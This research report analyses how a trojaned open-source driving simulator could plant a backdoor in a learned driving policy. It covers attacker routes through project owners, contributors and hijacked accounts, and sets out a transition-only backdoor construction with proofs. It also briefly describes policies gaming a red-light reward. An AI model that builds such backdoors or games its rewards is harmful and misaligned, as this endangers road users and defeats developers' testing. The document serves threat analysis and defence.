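# Supply-chain attacks through trojaned open-source simulators used to train autonomous vehicles

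## How a simulator could pass an attack on to a vehicle

A driving simulator is software that takes a driving program's actions, such as steering and braking, and returns what the vehicle would sense next. Developers train and test autonomous vehicles in simulators because doing so on public roads is slow, expensive and dangerous, and because engineers can replay a simulated near miss as often as needed. Several widely used simulators are open-source projects, so anyone can read their code and propose changes to it. One of them, CARLA, appears throughout the research and runs on the Unreal video-game engine.

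A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software, data or models that the victim obtains from others. Here, the attacker would hide code or data in a driving simulator that otherwise works as advertised (a trojaned simulator). Driving software that a developer trained in it would then behave in a way the attacker chose. For example, the software might have a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen signal called the trigger. The trigger could be an object in view or a pattern of movement, and without it the vehicle would drive normally. How much an attacker could change this way depends on which parts of the driving software learn from a simulator.

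### Driving software and what it takes from a simulator

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the traditional design as a pipeline of four stages. Perception uses sensor data to identify which objects are present, where they are, how fast they are moving and where the vehicle can drive. Prediction forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a safe and comfortable path, and control converts that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers can debug or replace each stage separately. Autoware, an open-source driving system, broadly follows this design, with maps and localisation (working out where the vehicle is) feeding into perception and planning.

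Separate stages work together poorly when each has its own goal. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a perception module can score well at detecting objects and still miss what the planner needs. This problem led developers towards "end-to-end" systems, which train the stages together around the final driving behaviour. Open-source projects are moving the same way. According to Autoware's *Architecture design*, version 2.0 adds AI planning alongside the older rule-based planning. Generators propose candidate trajectories, and a selector is meant to check them and pick one, but in release 2.0.0 the selector does not run yet and the user chooses a single generator at launch.

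A hand-written braking rule stays the same whatever a simulator returns, unless an engineer retunes it. A learned planner's behavior comes entirely from its training, so the more of the pipeline developers train in simulation, the more of it a simulator can influence.

Developers use simulators for three jobs, one of which is producing labelled sensor data. Before a perception model can be trained on photographs of real streets, somebody has to draw a box round every pedestrian. A simulator can produce these labels automatically because it already holds the position of every pedestrian it draws. *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021) treats such labels as a basic requirement of a good simulator. A tampered simulator could supply wrong labels, or altered images with correct labels.

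Developers also use simulators to train a policy, the learned rule that maps what a vehicle senses to what it does. The policy controls a vehicle in the simulated world and improves by trial and error.

Developers also use simulators for testing. Kaur and colleagues report that by 2019 Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. Waymo used proprietary simulators, so these figures show how heavily the industry relies on simulation, but not how exposed it is to open-source code. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) presents a framework that runs finished driving programs in CARLA, so researchers can test them without training their own. A trojaned simulator used only for testing would not change the policy, but it could hide a fault. If a developer trains and tests in the same simulator, the test does not check the training independently.

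### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each time step *t*, the policy receives a state s_t, such as a camera image together with the vehicle's speed, and picks an action a_t, such as a steering angle. The world changes in response, and this change is called the transition to the next state, s_{t+1}. The policy also receives a reward r_t, a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

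For their survey, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 papers that use CARLA. More than 80% of the studies relied on "model-free" methods, in which the policy learns directly from its experience and builds no separate model of how the world moves. Many of these methods keep a running estimate, V(s), of the reward that can still follow from a state. After each step they compute a target:

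y_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1})

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If the target is higher than the old estimate V(s_t), the action turned out better than expected and training makes it more likely. If the target is lower, training makes the action rarer.

Suppose a car brakes at a crossing, the reward for that step is 0, the old estimate of the value of braking is 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the next state has a value of 12, the target is 11.88 and the car will brake more readily next time. If the next state has a value of 5, the target is 4.95 and the car will brake less readily. The reward is the same in both cases, so whoever controls the next state can influence what the policy learns.

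Delavari and colleagues explain that in CARLA, a server program handles all the physics, image rendering and updates to the world, while client programs hold the driving logic. The simulator therefore always supplies the transition and the resulting state. The reward can come from either the simulator or the user's own code. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that two common robotics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive actions and return states, and users calculate the reward in their own code. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* documents that the driving simulator's standard environment returns a reward at every step. This reward includes points for forward progress, a small bonus for speed, and a final score of +10 for reaching the destination or −5 for leaving the road or hitting another vehicle. Users can replace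 this reward function with their own.

| Part of the loop | Where it is computed |
|---|---|
| State | In the simulator |
| Action | In the policy, which the user runs |
| Transition | In the simulator |
| Reward | In the user's code, or in the simulator by default (MetaDrive) |

A user who writes the reward function keeps that part of the training loop out of an attacker's direct control. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses its own reward to train a planner in CARLA. The reward for each step is the share of the route that the car completed in that step, scaled down for lesser offences such as speeding, with a further penalty for collisions and running red lights. This protection is only partial, because the reward still depends on facts from the simulator, such as where the car is and whether it has hit something. Rathbun and colleagues also prove that an attacker who can neither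 see nor change the rewards can still plant a backdoor by altering transitions alone.

Policies can also pick up strange habits from a simulator that nobody has tampered with. Jaeger and colleagues also trained with an older reward design, called Roach, which rewards a car at every step for travelling at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green for a short time, and some policies learned to wait through the green and collect easy reward at the next red. Many stopped doing this with more training, though they still approached green lights more slowly than usual. The habit came from the combination of a reward and a light cycle set by different groups, without anyone programming it.

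### From a pull request to a vehicle

Changes to an open-source project usually arrive as pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people review before they are merged into the main code. The *Pull request guidelines* for Autoware, a driving system, describe a typical sequence. The contributor discusses the idea with the maintainers (the people who can accept changes or publish releases), makes a personal copy of the code, writes the change and its tests, and opens the pull request. Reviewers comment, the contributor answers or revises, and automated checks run. Once the reviewers approve, anyone with write access can merge the change, and the guidelines encourage contributors to merge their own. Simulator projects work similarly. CARLA, for example, requires new code for ScenarioRunner, a companion project that stages traffic situations, to pass automated checks before it is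 merged.

After a change is merged, a build turns the source code into a program that runs. CARLA's *Download* page offers a nightly build, made automatically from the latest changes to the development branch, with a warning to use it at one's own risk. A merged change can therefore reach some users before any maintainer decides to publish a release. CARLA's *Quick start package installation* describes a more convenient packaged version, which contains a precompiled simulator, the Python library that connects a user's program to it, and some example scripts. Linux users can instead run a container image, a bundle with the software already set up. People who install CARLA in either way run a program that somebody else compiled. They can read the public source code, but it matches their copy only if the program was built faithfully from it.

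The developer then trains a driving model in the simulator. Jaeger and colleagues ran their largest CARLA training for a week on one machine with eight graphics processors and collected 300 million samples, all from the simulator. Training produces a model, which is essentially a large file of numbers. If the developer installs that model in a vehicle (sim-to-real transfer), the simulator is not installed with it.

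The main difference between a trojaned simulator and most other supply-chain attacks on cars is that the simulator's influence would ordinarily survive only in the numbers that make up the driving policy. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) traces the chain from upstream libraries through build systems to the signed updates that vehicles receive, and reports code scans of Autoware, Apollo and openpilot. Such scans look for weaknesses in the driving software's code and dependencies, which would not ordinarily include a simulator that a developer used months earlier.

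The last steps are also the least certain. Jaeger and colleagues gave their planner perfect information about its surroundings from the simulator and tested it only in simulation. Delavari and colleagues list sim-to-real transfer among the field's persistent problems. A developer might train a policy further on real driving data, surround it with hand-written safety rules, or never put it in a car. Any of these would weaken the link between simulator code and a vehicle's behaviour on the road.

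### Three ways in and two effects

A dishonest project owner has the easiest access because they need nobody's approval to change the simulator. Rathbun and colleagues build their threat model (a statement of what an attacker can see and change, and what they want) around a developer who makes an accurate simulator, then tampers with it and releases it. But the owner does not know what task a user will train for, so the tampering has to work for any task. It must also let policies learn their tasks well enough that users keep trusting the simulator.

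An attacker who contributes to an established project has to get a change past reviewers, and the change has to survive later edits by people who do not know its purpose. In return, the attacker gains the project's reputation and existing users. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators as an immediate precaution because users can inspect the code, though they add that inspection is not infallible. That advice makes sense against a dishonest owner who distributes a closed program, but it is less useful against a malicious contributor, whose change reaches users only after reviewers of an open-source project have missed it.

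The third way is to hijack something the project already trusts. An attacker can take over a maintainer's account. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how a hacker did this to a developer of an OVHcloud tool and replaced the tool's release files with a program that steals secrets. An attacker can also compromise a dependency, a separate library that the simulator needs in order to run. Neither method needs approval from the people who review the simulator's own code. Haque and colleagues cite Ladisa and colleagues, who catalogued 107 ways to attack open-source software during contribution, build or distribution and linked them to 94 real incidents.

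However the malicious code gets into the simulator, it can do two kinds of harm. It can act as ordinary malware on the training machine, where it could steal passwords, source code or finished models, as it could from inside any other program. It can also alter what the vehicle's software learns, because the simulator can do its normal job while returning some states, labels or rewards that serve the attacker.

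Malware and data poisoning can overlap. Some earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning assumed that the attacker could access the training machine's memory, which Rathbun and colleagues observe would often require malware there. A trojaned simulator doesn't need that access, because the training data already passes through it. Security tools that watch for stolen files or odd network connections may catch ordinary malware, but a simulator that returns a misleading state makes no suspicious connection. Defenders would need to look for evidence in the simulator's code, the data it produced and the policy's behaviour.

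Changing what a vehicle learns also takes longer than theft. A thief may need a bad release to stay online for only a few hours. An attacker who wants to change a vehicle's behaviour needs a developer to download the release, finish a training run with it, keep the resulting policy and eventually deploy it, and the attacker controls none of those decisions.

### Bugs and attacks on finished models

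A simulator can mislead a policy without any attacker. OSV's *CVE-2024-33903* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that CARLA's collision sensor mishandled some situations involving pedestrians or bicycles in versions up to 0.9.15.2. It rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.9 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2024-33903*, from the United States government's database, gives the same description, and neither record mentions intent. A developer whose reward depended on that sensor could have trained a policy that received too little penalty for hitting a cyclist. Jaeger and colleagues used CARLA 0.9.15, an affected version. This does not show that the flaw affected their results, but it illustrates how many people's work can depend on a shared simulator with the same fault.

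Unlike an accidental bug, a backdoor has a trigger that an attacker chose in advance and can decide when to present. A faulty collision sensor might make a policy drive somewhat less safely around bicycles in general, and ordinary tests with bicycles have a fair chance of exposing the problem. A tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger may never try it. Bugs and backdoors are harder to tell apart from the code alone, because a reviewer can see that a sensor is faulty without being able to see whether someone put the fault there deliberately.

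Many attacks in driving-security research target finished models. They are easy to confuse with trojaned simulators because researchers often stage them in CARLA. In a typical attack, someone searches for a printed pattern that an already trained model misreads, then places it beside the road. Nobody has tampered with the training or the simulator, which serves only as a safe place for the experiment. The attacker exploits a weakness the model already had, whereas a trojaned simulator creates one. Retraining from scratch in a clean simulator should therefore remove a backdoor that came from a trojaned one, but the retrained model may well still misread the same sort of printed pattern.

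### Whether it has happened

A search on 6 December 2026, with one query each for web pages, news and research preprints, found no publicly documented case of anyone trojaning a driving simulator to alter what a vehicle learns. The nearest news story, *Fake Car Diagnostic Tools on GitHub Target Repair Shops with Malware* (Ahmed, 2026), describes 16 fake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used real automotive code and AI-written descriptions to lure repair technicians into installing ordinary malware. The attackers acted as dishonest project owners and targeted repair shops rather than developers who train driving software.

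Rathbun and colleagues call the threat of malicious simulator developers "previously unexplored", and few people therefore had reason to look for it before 2026. Three queries cannot rule out an obscure case, and an undetected one would leave no report. Investigators could also mistake a crash caused by a backdoor for an ordinary failure of the driving software, unless they examined the simulator in which the policy had trained.

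## Who uses open-source driving simulators, and why an attacker might target them

No attack of this kind has been documented, so any estimate of the risk has to start with who uses these simulators and what they use them for.

### Seven simulators and their users

| Simulator | Maintainer | Status in December 2026 | Main documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Embodied AI Foundation and Computer Vision Center | Active | Training and testing |
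| SUMO | Staff of the German Aerospace Center, within the Eclipse Foundation | Active | Traffic studies and testing |
| AWSIM | Autoware Foundation | Active | Testing |
| MetaDrive | An academic project linked to UCLA | Available | Training and testing, in research |
| Waymax | Waymo | Available for non-commercial use | Training and testing, in research |
| AlpaSim | NVIDIA | Active | Testing, and since 2026 also training |
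| LGSVL | LG, until 2022 | Ended | Testing |

CARLA has the broadest purpose. Its GitHub page describes it as a tool for developing, training and validating driving systems. A non-profit and a Spanish research centre run the project, and its news page lists two companies that joined its consortium, the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2022 and the simulation company Synkrotron in 2023. NVIDIA says CARLA's user base is over 150,000 developers of autonomous vehicles. Elsewhere it calls them "active developers", a narrower description that would hardly fit someone who tried CARLA once and gave up.

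SUMO simulates traffic across whole cities but does not draw what a car's camera would see. It can also control the traffic around a car in CARLA, so a fault in SUMO could affect a driving policy trained in CARLA. Helmholtz's *SUMO* credits most of the development to employees of the German Aerospace Center. Hilbrich's *Eclipse SUMO and openMobility*, a presentation from the center, reports more than 50,000 downloads in 2019 and describes the users as mainly scientific. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse SUMO*, companies were also building SUMO into products they sold. The project is still active, and Banse's *Eclipse SUMO 1.26.0 Is Now Available!* (2026) announced a January release that fixed bugs in lane changing and at roundabouts.

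Autoware's *AWSIM simulator* describes AWSIM as a tool for developing and testing Autoware. The Japanese company TIER IV created it, and the Autoware Foundation's *AWSIM* records its transfer to the foundation on 7 May 2026. AWSIM exchanges the same kinds of messages with Autoware as a real vehicle does, so software is easy to move between the simulator and the vehicle.

MetaDrive and Waymax mainly serve researchers. MetaDrive's developers built it for reinforcement learning, and UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Leads NSF-Funded Effort to Build Open-Source Autonomous Driving Simulation* (2023) reports a three-year, $960,000 grant to build a larger platform on it. Waymo, the robotaxi company, published Waymax for outside researchers. Waymax represents road users as simple boxes and can draw on more than 570 hours of recorded driving (Waymo, 2023). Its licence allows only non-commercial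 use, so a company could not lawfully use it to develop a product.

NVIDIA originally introduced AlpaSim for testing end-to-end driving models, with more than 900 reconstructed scenes. Later in 2026, in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the company announced AlpaGym, a companion program that trains models by reinforcement learning inside AlpaSim.

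### What paper counts and stars leave out

One published count covers only studies of corner cases, which are rare and dangerous situations that driving software may handle badly. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 of these studies in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*. CARLA was the most common simulator but appeared in only 21 of the studies (19%). LGSVL, which LG had already abandoned, appeared in 12, and SUMO in 5. Another 12 studies did not name a simulator, and 17 used real-world data.

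Testing was far more common than training in this sample. Researchers used corner cases to test or validate driving software in 40 studies and to train or optimise it in 8. In another 40, they did not state a purpose. The focus on corner cases explains part of the gap, because people often collect dangerous situations for testing. Many researchers also use CARLA for training, and Delavari and colleagues reviewed roughly 100 papers on reinforcement learning in it.

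Paper counts are a poor measure of commercial use. Each paper counts once, whether its driving policy stayed in a laboratory or went into a product, and companies that publish nothing are not counted. Shimanuki and colleagues observe that industry leaders keep much of their methods secret to protect a competitive advantage.

GitHub stars are an even weaker guide to use, because anyone with an account can add one without ever running the program. Ecosyste.ms' *carla simulator*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, gives CARLA 12,645 stars, while Ecosyste.ms' *Eclipse SUMO* gives SUMO 3,651. Yet SUMO had many times that number of downloads in 2019 alone. Downloads can overstate use, because a machine that reinstalls the program every night adds to the total each time. None of these figures identifies a car maker that trains in an open simulator and installs the result.

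Direct evidence about use in deployed systems is rare. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on three open-source driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. However, they knew of no deployed system that used any of the three.

### Why an attacker might choose a simulator

By getting one change accepted into a popular simulator, an attacker could reach many victims, including users of products that connect to it. CARLA's list of such products includes tools from the engineering companies AVL and Ansys and from MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, as well as links to the Apollo and Autoware driving systems.

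But these users do not all run the same version. Wong and colleagues used CARLA 0.9.10, released in September 2020, about five years before their study. A malicious change in a new release would not reach anyone still using an old one. If the malicious code were already in the old release, though, those users would keep running it long after the maintainers had removed it from newer ones. In either case, many of the known users are researchers whose driving policies will never control a real car.

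Simulators also run on machines worth breaking into. NVIDIA instructs *AlpaGym* users to log in to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. The default model has 10 billion parameters and needs two graphics processors. On a shared computing cluster, part of AlpaGym runs on the login node, where people submit jobs. Malicious code there might find saved logins or unreleased models.

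Login theft is a serious danger to simulator users, but it gives an attacker little reason to prefer a simulator as a target. An attacker who only wanted logins could reach more people through a general machine-learning library, including people at companies that never install an open-source simulator.

Maps and other digital assets are harder to inspect than source code. A reviewer can read changed code line by line, but a game-engine map is typically a binary file that people cannot read without the right program. CARLA's *Releases* offers a separate archive of additional maps with version 0.9.15. Outside companies supply some of the content. For example, CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) added a large open-cast mine from Synkrotron. Generative AI makes inspection harder still, because nobody can tell from a model's file of numbers what it will draw. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF,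 2025) describes a version that works with an NVIDIA model to restyle CARLA's images from a written prompt, such as by changing the weather or buildings.

An attacker who tried to contribute a large asset would face obstacles, though. Synkrotron is a known company with a reputation to lose, and an anonymous newcomer who offered a map of a whole town would probably attract more attention than one who offered a ten-line fix. An altered map also affects only people who train vehicles on it, and few developers of city cars would use a map of an open-cast mine. The greater worry is that an attacker could take over the account of a supplier the project already trusts.

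Simulators may also appeal to attackers because people expect simulation to be imperfect. In Shimanuki and colleagues' sample, 51 of the 110 studies listed problems with simulation among their limitations, including poor reproducibility and differences from the real world. A developer whose policy brakes for no obvious reason may therefore blame the simulator's lack of realism long before suspecting an attacker.

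Engineers at comma.ai, which makes the openpilot driver-assistance software, built a simulator that takes a recorded camera image and redraws it as if the car had been slightly to one side. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) explains that the redrawn images contained small, unintentional flaws, which became worse as the simulated car moved further from its recorded position. The policy learned to predict its next action from these flaws instead of from the road.

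The case supports the argument by showing that a policy can learn from image details that a person would dismiss as noise, but it also shows competent developers tracing a bad habit back to their simulator. Low expectations can even work against an attacker, because a developer who distrusts simulated images has good reason to retrain the policy on real ones. A backdoor also may not depend on low expectations, since a policy that behaves normally without the trigger shows no odd behavior for the developer to explain.

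An attacker's best reason to target a simulator is that a policy trained in it can retain the effects of tampering, and other people may then build on that policy. NVIDIA reports more than 400,000 downloads of its Alpamayo driving models and recommends them as teachers for smaller models that can run inside a car. If NVIDIA had trained one of these teachers in a compromised simulator, the effects might reach developers who had never installed it.

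A smaller model trained to copy the teacher's answers to a set of examples may never learn the hidden response if none of those examples contains the trigger. Unlike a thief, who can test stolen passwords, an attacker who tampered with a simulator may also never find out which policies learned the response or whether later training erased it.

### What large developers use instead

A compromised open-source simulator can affect a car's training only if the car's developer uses it. Several developers have built their own simulators, increasingly as world models, which are neural networks that have learned from recordings to predict what a vehicle would sense next. A world model does the same job as CARLA without hand-built streets or hand-written traffic rules.

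Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that generates both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with lasers. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from its sister company Google DeepMind. Waymo was already using its own simulators, such as Simulation City, to evaluate its driving software. Waymax is a separate tool for outsiders, so its popularity among researchers is not a measure of the risk to Waymo's cars.

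Goff and colleagues describe comma.ai's method in more detail. At each step, the policy outputs how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate or brake. A mathematical model of the car converts that output into a new position, and the world model generates the camera's view from there. The world model also receives a short stretch of the original recording from a few seconds later as a goal. This lets it compute a path back to where the human driver ended up, and the policy learns to imitate that path. The main version trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving.

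The resulting policy went into a driver-assistance system used on real roads. Goff and colleagues consider traditional simulators useful for testing but too limited to capture the complexity of real driving. comma.ai has used open-source simulators for testing. An older guide, *openpilot in simulator*, explains how to connect the software to CARLA, and the project has also had an automated test in MetaDrive. A trojaned copy of either simulator would not have supplied this policy's training experience.

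Researchers at the Chinese car maker Xiaomi did something similar in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). They further trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning inside a world model, and it then crashed less and completed more scenarios than the version they compared it with. Car makers' private tools also occasionally appear in academic work. One study in Shimanuki and colleagues' sample used SPAS, a proprietary simulator at Volvo Cars.

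In-house simulators still contain outside material. Xiaomi's researchers built their training scenes from NavSim, a public driving benchmark. comma.ai's world model compresses its images with a ready-made component of Stable Diffusion, a publicly released image generator. An attacker who tampered with such a dataset or component might reach a company that avoids open-source simulators, though that would be a different attack from the one this report covers.

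Waymo and comma.ai already have vehicles on the road, and they control the simulators they describe using for their own driving software. This is a serious objection to the idea that one bad change to CARLA could endanger traffic everywhere. But the evidence covers only a few companies, and Tesla and Wayve are not among them. A company that describes its most advanced simulator may also use open-source ones for other work, such as producing labelled images or trying out an idea.

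### Who remains exposed

University groups are the most visible users, and some also have real cars. University at Buffalo's *TRAVL driving simulator virtual worlds (part III)* describes a virtual copy of a campus road, and researchers test a Lincoln MKZ on the real one. They use CARLA's virtual environments to study how automated vehicles interact with other road users, which doesn't mean they train the Lincoln's software there. Still, simulation is much more closely connected to real driving in a laboratory like this than in a project that runs only on a computer.

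Start-ups have a financial reason to use free tools, and a young company is unlikely to have thousands of hours of recorded driving to build a world model from. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Unveils Advances in Open Digital and Physical AI* suggests that releases such as AlpaSim could help academic labs and start-ups experiment more safely and cheaply. It is hard to establish how many start-ups deploy a policy trained this way, because small companies seldom publish their training methods. They are also less likely than a large car maker to employ someone to check the simulator.

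Companies can also be exposed through a model they adopt. TIER IV was among the first to adopt Alpamayo 1, and S&P Global's *Tier IV accelerates autonomous driving collaboration with Nvidia using Alpamayo and Cosmos* reports that it has added the model to Autoware. Flaherty, in *Open-source AI model and tools for driverless cars*, names the car makers JLR and Lucid as users of the same model. Autoware is also moving towards production vehicles. Autoware Foundation's *Newsroom* announced a partnership with the chipmaker Renesas in September 2026 and an open end-to-end driving model in November. A trojaned simulator would have to get into NVIDIA's own training before it could reach these companies through Alpamayo. NVIDIA's training is a harder target than a student's computer, but a single successful attack there could spread much further.

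Suppliers and contractors are easier to overlook because they may use a simulator for somebody else. According to the CARLA project, Synkrotron is its exclusive agent in China and sells a service that runs CARLA simulations in the cloud. Synkrotron's customers may therefore depend on CARLA without downloading it. AVL recommends CARLA alongside its own tools for verification and validation. MATLAB users can train perception systems on CARLA's data.

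Contractors that use a simulator can also contribute to its code. ARA, an American research company, announced that its Neya Systems division would move CARLA to a newer version of the Unreal Engine. The division needed the upgrade for a virtual testbed it was building for a competition run by DARPA, the United States military's research agency. An engine upgrade changes far more of a simulator than an ordinary pull request does, and the project's other users have to rely on the result.

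People who still use LGSVL have the least protection. When LG closed the project, it said it would no longer fix bugs or review pull requests, and it offered no plan to hand the project to anyone else. It also mentioned more than 500 forks, separate copies that other people can change, and allowed users to share modified versions non-commercially. The last official release needed an LG cloud service to download its maps and vehicles, and LG promised only a reasonable effort to keep that service running until June 2022. Volunteers started *SORA SVL* as a replacement so that researchers could keep using the simulator. Anyone who runs LGSVL this way has to trust the fork's publisher and the server's operator, and no original maintainer is left to warn them if either turns malicious.

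## Proofs about what a simulator can teach

Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning relied on reading or changing rewards. Rathbun and colleagues proved that a simulator can plant a backdoor without doing either, in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their proof describes an idealised learner, so how well it applies to a real one depends on how well its premises hold there.

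### The honest problem and the altered one

The developer wants a policy that solves a decision problem M, which consists of the states S, actions, transitions, rewards and discount γ of the training loop described earlier. A policy is optimal in M if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

A trojaned simulator gives the learner a different problem, M′, while the developer believes it is still M.

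| Part | Honest problem M | Altered problem M′ |
|---|---|---|
| States | Ordinary states | Ordinary states, copies that contain the trigger, and copies that mark a penalty period |
| Actions | The policy's possible actions | The same |
| Transitions | Follow from the policy's action | The same in ordinary states, except that a trigger sometimes appears; altered after a trigger |
| Rewards | The user's function | The same function, applied to what happens in M′ |
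| Discount | γ | The same |

The trigger appears occasionally in M′. If the policy responds with the attacker's chosen action, a⁺, the simulator does not carry it out, and the drive continues as if there had been no trigger. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces the policy's actions with random ones for a while. The simulated physics stays accurate throughout.

The penalty comes from the user's own reward function. A car that steers at random soon leaves its lane or hits something, and the function correctly gives it a low score. The attacker doesn't need to know how the function works, as long as random driving scores badly.

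Suppose that a policy can expect a return of 100 if it takes a⁺ when the trigger appears, and 80 if it ignores the trigger and suffers the random actions. If it takes a⁺ with probability p, its expected return is:

100p + 80(1 − p) = 80 + 20p

This is highest when p = 1, so a learner that maximises reward will always take the attacker's action. As in the earlier braking example, the states that follow an action determine what the policy learns about it.

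The attacker's action a⁺ carries no penalty in M′ because the simulator never executes it, but a real vehicle would execute it. If a⁺ were hard acceleration, the policy would have learned that accelerating at the trigger is harmless, even at a busy junction.

### The two theorems

Rathbun and colleagues prove two statements about any policy π* that is optimal in M′.

**Theorem 1.** π* takes a⁺ in every triggered state. In symbols, π*(a⁺ | δ(s)) = 1 for every ordinary state s, where δ(s) is s with the trigger added.

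**Theorem 2.** π* is also optimal in M for every ordinary state.

Theorem 1 shows that the attacker can control the policy when the trigger is present. For continuous actions such as steering and acceleration, it only guarantees an action within a chosen tolerance of a⁺. Theorem 2 shows that without the trigger, the policy drives as well as any policy that an untampered simulator could have produced, so ordinary testing would miss the attack.

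The proof compares M′ with an intermediate problem that has the same extra states but no random actions. The trigger has no effect in that problem, so the best possible return is the same as in M. Adding random actions cannot raise this maximum. A policy that always takes a⁺ at the trigger and otherwise drives optimally never incurs a random action, so it reaches the maximum. A policy that sometimes takes a different action at the trigger does incur random actions and falls short, which proves Theorem 1. Theorem 2 follows because an optimal policy never incurs the penalty, and removing the penalty from M′ leaves M.

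*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) had already proved a similar pair of theorems for an attacker who can rewrite rewards. It also showed that adding a fixed bonus to the reward for the attacker's action does not always work. In one counterexample, the bonus gives a slow route a higher total reward than a fast one, so the policy drives worse even without the trigger and the developer might notice. The 2026 attack avoids this problem because it adds no bonus.

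Older theory was less encouraging for an attacker who controls only transitions. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) found that optimally poisoning transitions was much harder than poisoning rewards, and sometimes impossible. But the attacker in that paper wanted to teach an entire policy of their choosing. With M′, the attacker needs to teach only a single action in extra states they have added, and the policy can still drive well everywhere else.

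M′ is also slightly unrealistic. In a standard decision problem, the next state depends only on the current state and action. In M′, after the policy takes a⁺, the next state depends on what the policy would have done without the trigger, which a simulator cannot look up. Rathbun and colleagues' working attack therefore differs a little from the problem in their proofs, and only experiments can show how much the difference matters.

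### What happens when the premises fail

The penalty works only if random actions are worse than sensible ones. Where every action is equally good, ignoring the trigger doesn't reduce the learner's reward, so the learner has no incentive to prefer a⁺. Rathbun and colleagues give the example of two equally long paths to a destination. They argue that the attack would probably still work, because a policy that loses control at such a point will usually reach a state where random actions do reduce its reward. This is easy to believe of a car in traffic, but less convincing for a simulated task in which the policy only occasionally chooses between similar routes.

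Their formal assumption is stronger than it needs to be. It requires that, for any policy that does no better than random in some state, there is a sensible policy that does strictly better from *every* state. Many journeys cannot meet this condition. If a policy drives at random before a junction and perfectly after it, and the car never returns to the junction, no other policy can do better from the states after the junction. The argument seems to need only the weaker claim that a policy is not optimal if it acts at random in a state it might reach. Most driving tasks would satisfy that.

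The theorems also require triggered states to be distinct from ordinary ones. If the same camera image could be either, the policy would have to respond the same way in both cases. It might take a⁺ in ordinary traffic, which would lower its return and could alert the developer, or it might learn to ignore the trigger. *SleeperNets* makes the same assumption but notes that an attack can still work with some overlap if the ambiguous states are rare in ordinary training.

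A state can be distinct in this mathematical sense and still look normal. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) tested a defence with a proven guarantee, which filters each state so that only "safe" features reach the policy. The filter removed a simple trigger in the Atari game Breakout, but a trigger that resembled the game's normal images passed through. The policy still responded to that trigger, so it could distinguish states that the defence could not.

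The theorems also do not cover real roads. The set S contains only the ordinary states of the simulated task, and the theorems apply only to states in M′. On a real street, the policy might mistake something else for the trigger, or might fail to recognise the real trigger in bad light. Theorem 2 likewise guarantees good driving only in the honest version of the simulator.

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the learner finds an optimal policy, because neural networks trained for a limited time seldom do. In the example above, a policy whose return in triggered states is 99 instead of 100 must take a⁺ at least 95% of the time, since each refusal lowers the return by 20 points on average. If random driving lowered the return by only 1 point, a policy could score 99 without ever taking a⁺. A near-optimal learner is therefore predictable only where random actions lower the return substantially.

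A rare trigger weakens the incentive further. If the trigger appears on one drive in 100, a policy that always ignores it averages 99.8 over all its drives, which is hard to distinguish from 100 given the normal variation in training. The theorems hold however rare the trigger is, because a policy that mishandles even the rarest event is by definition not optimal. They do not establish how much training a real learner would need. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success varied widely with its settings.

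Developers cannot rely on weak learning for protection, though, because they want policies that can handle rare dangers, such as a child running into the road. A learner that can pick up the right response to these from a few examples may also learn to respond to a rare trigger.

The theorems cover only policies that maximise reward, not perception models that learn from a simulator's labels or policies that copy recorded driving. An attacker might well corrupt either, but would need a different method, and a defender would need different evidence to judge the risk.

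### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If a policy did learn a backdoor, a developer might not be able to find it by examining the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding a backdoor this way is sometimes impossible in practice. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

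A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

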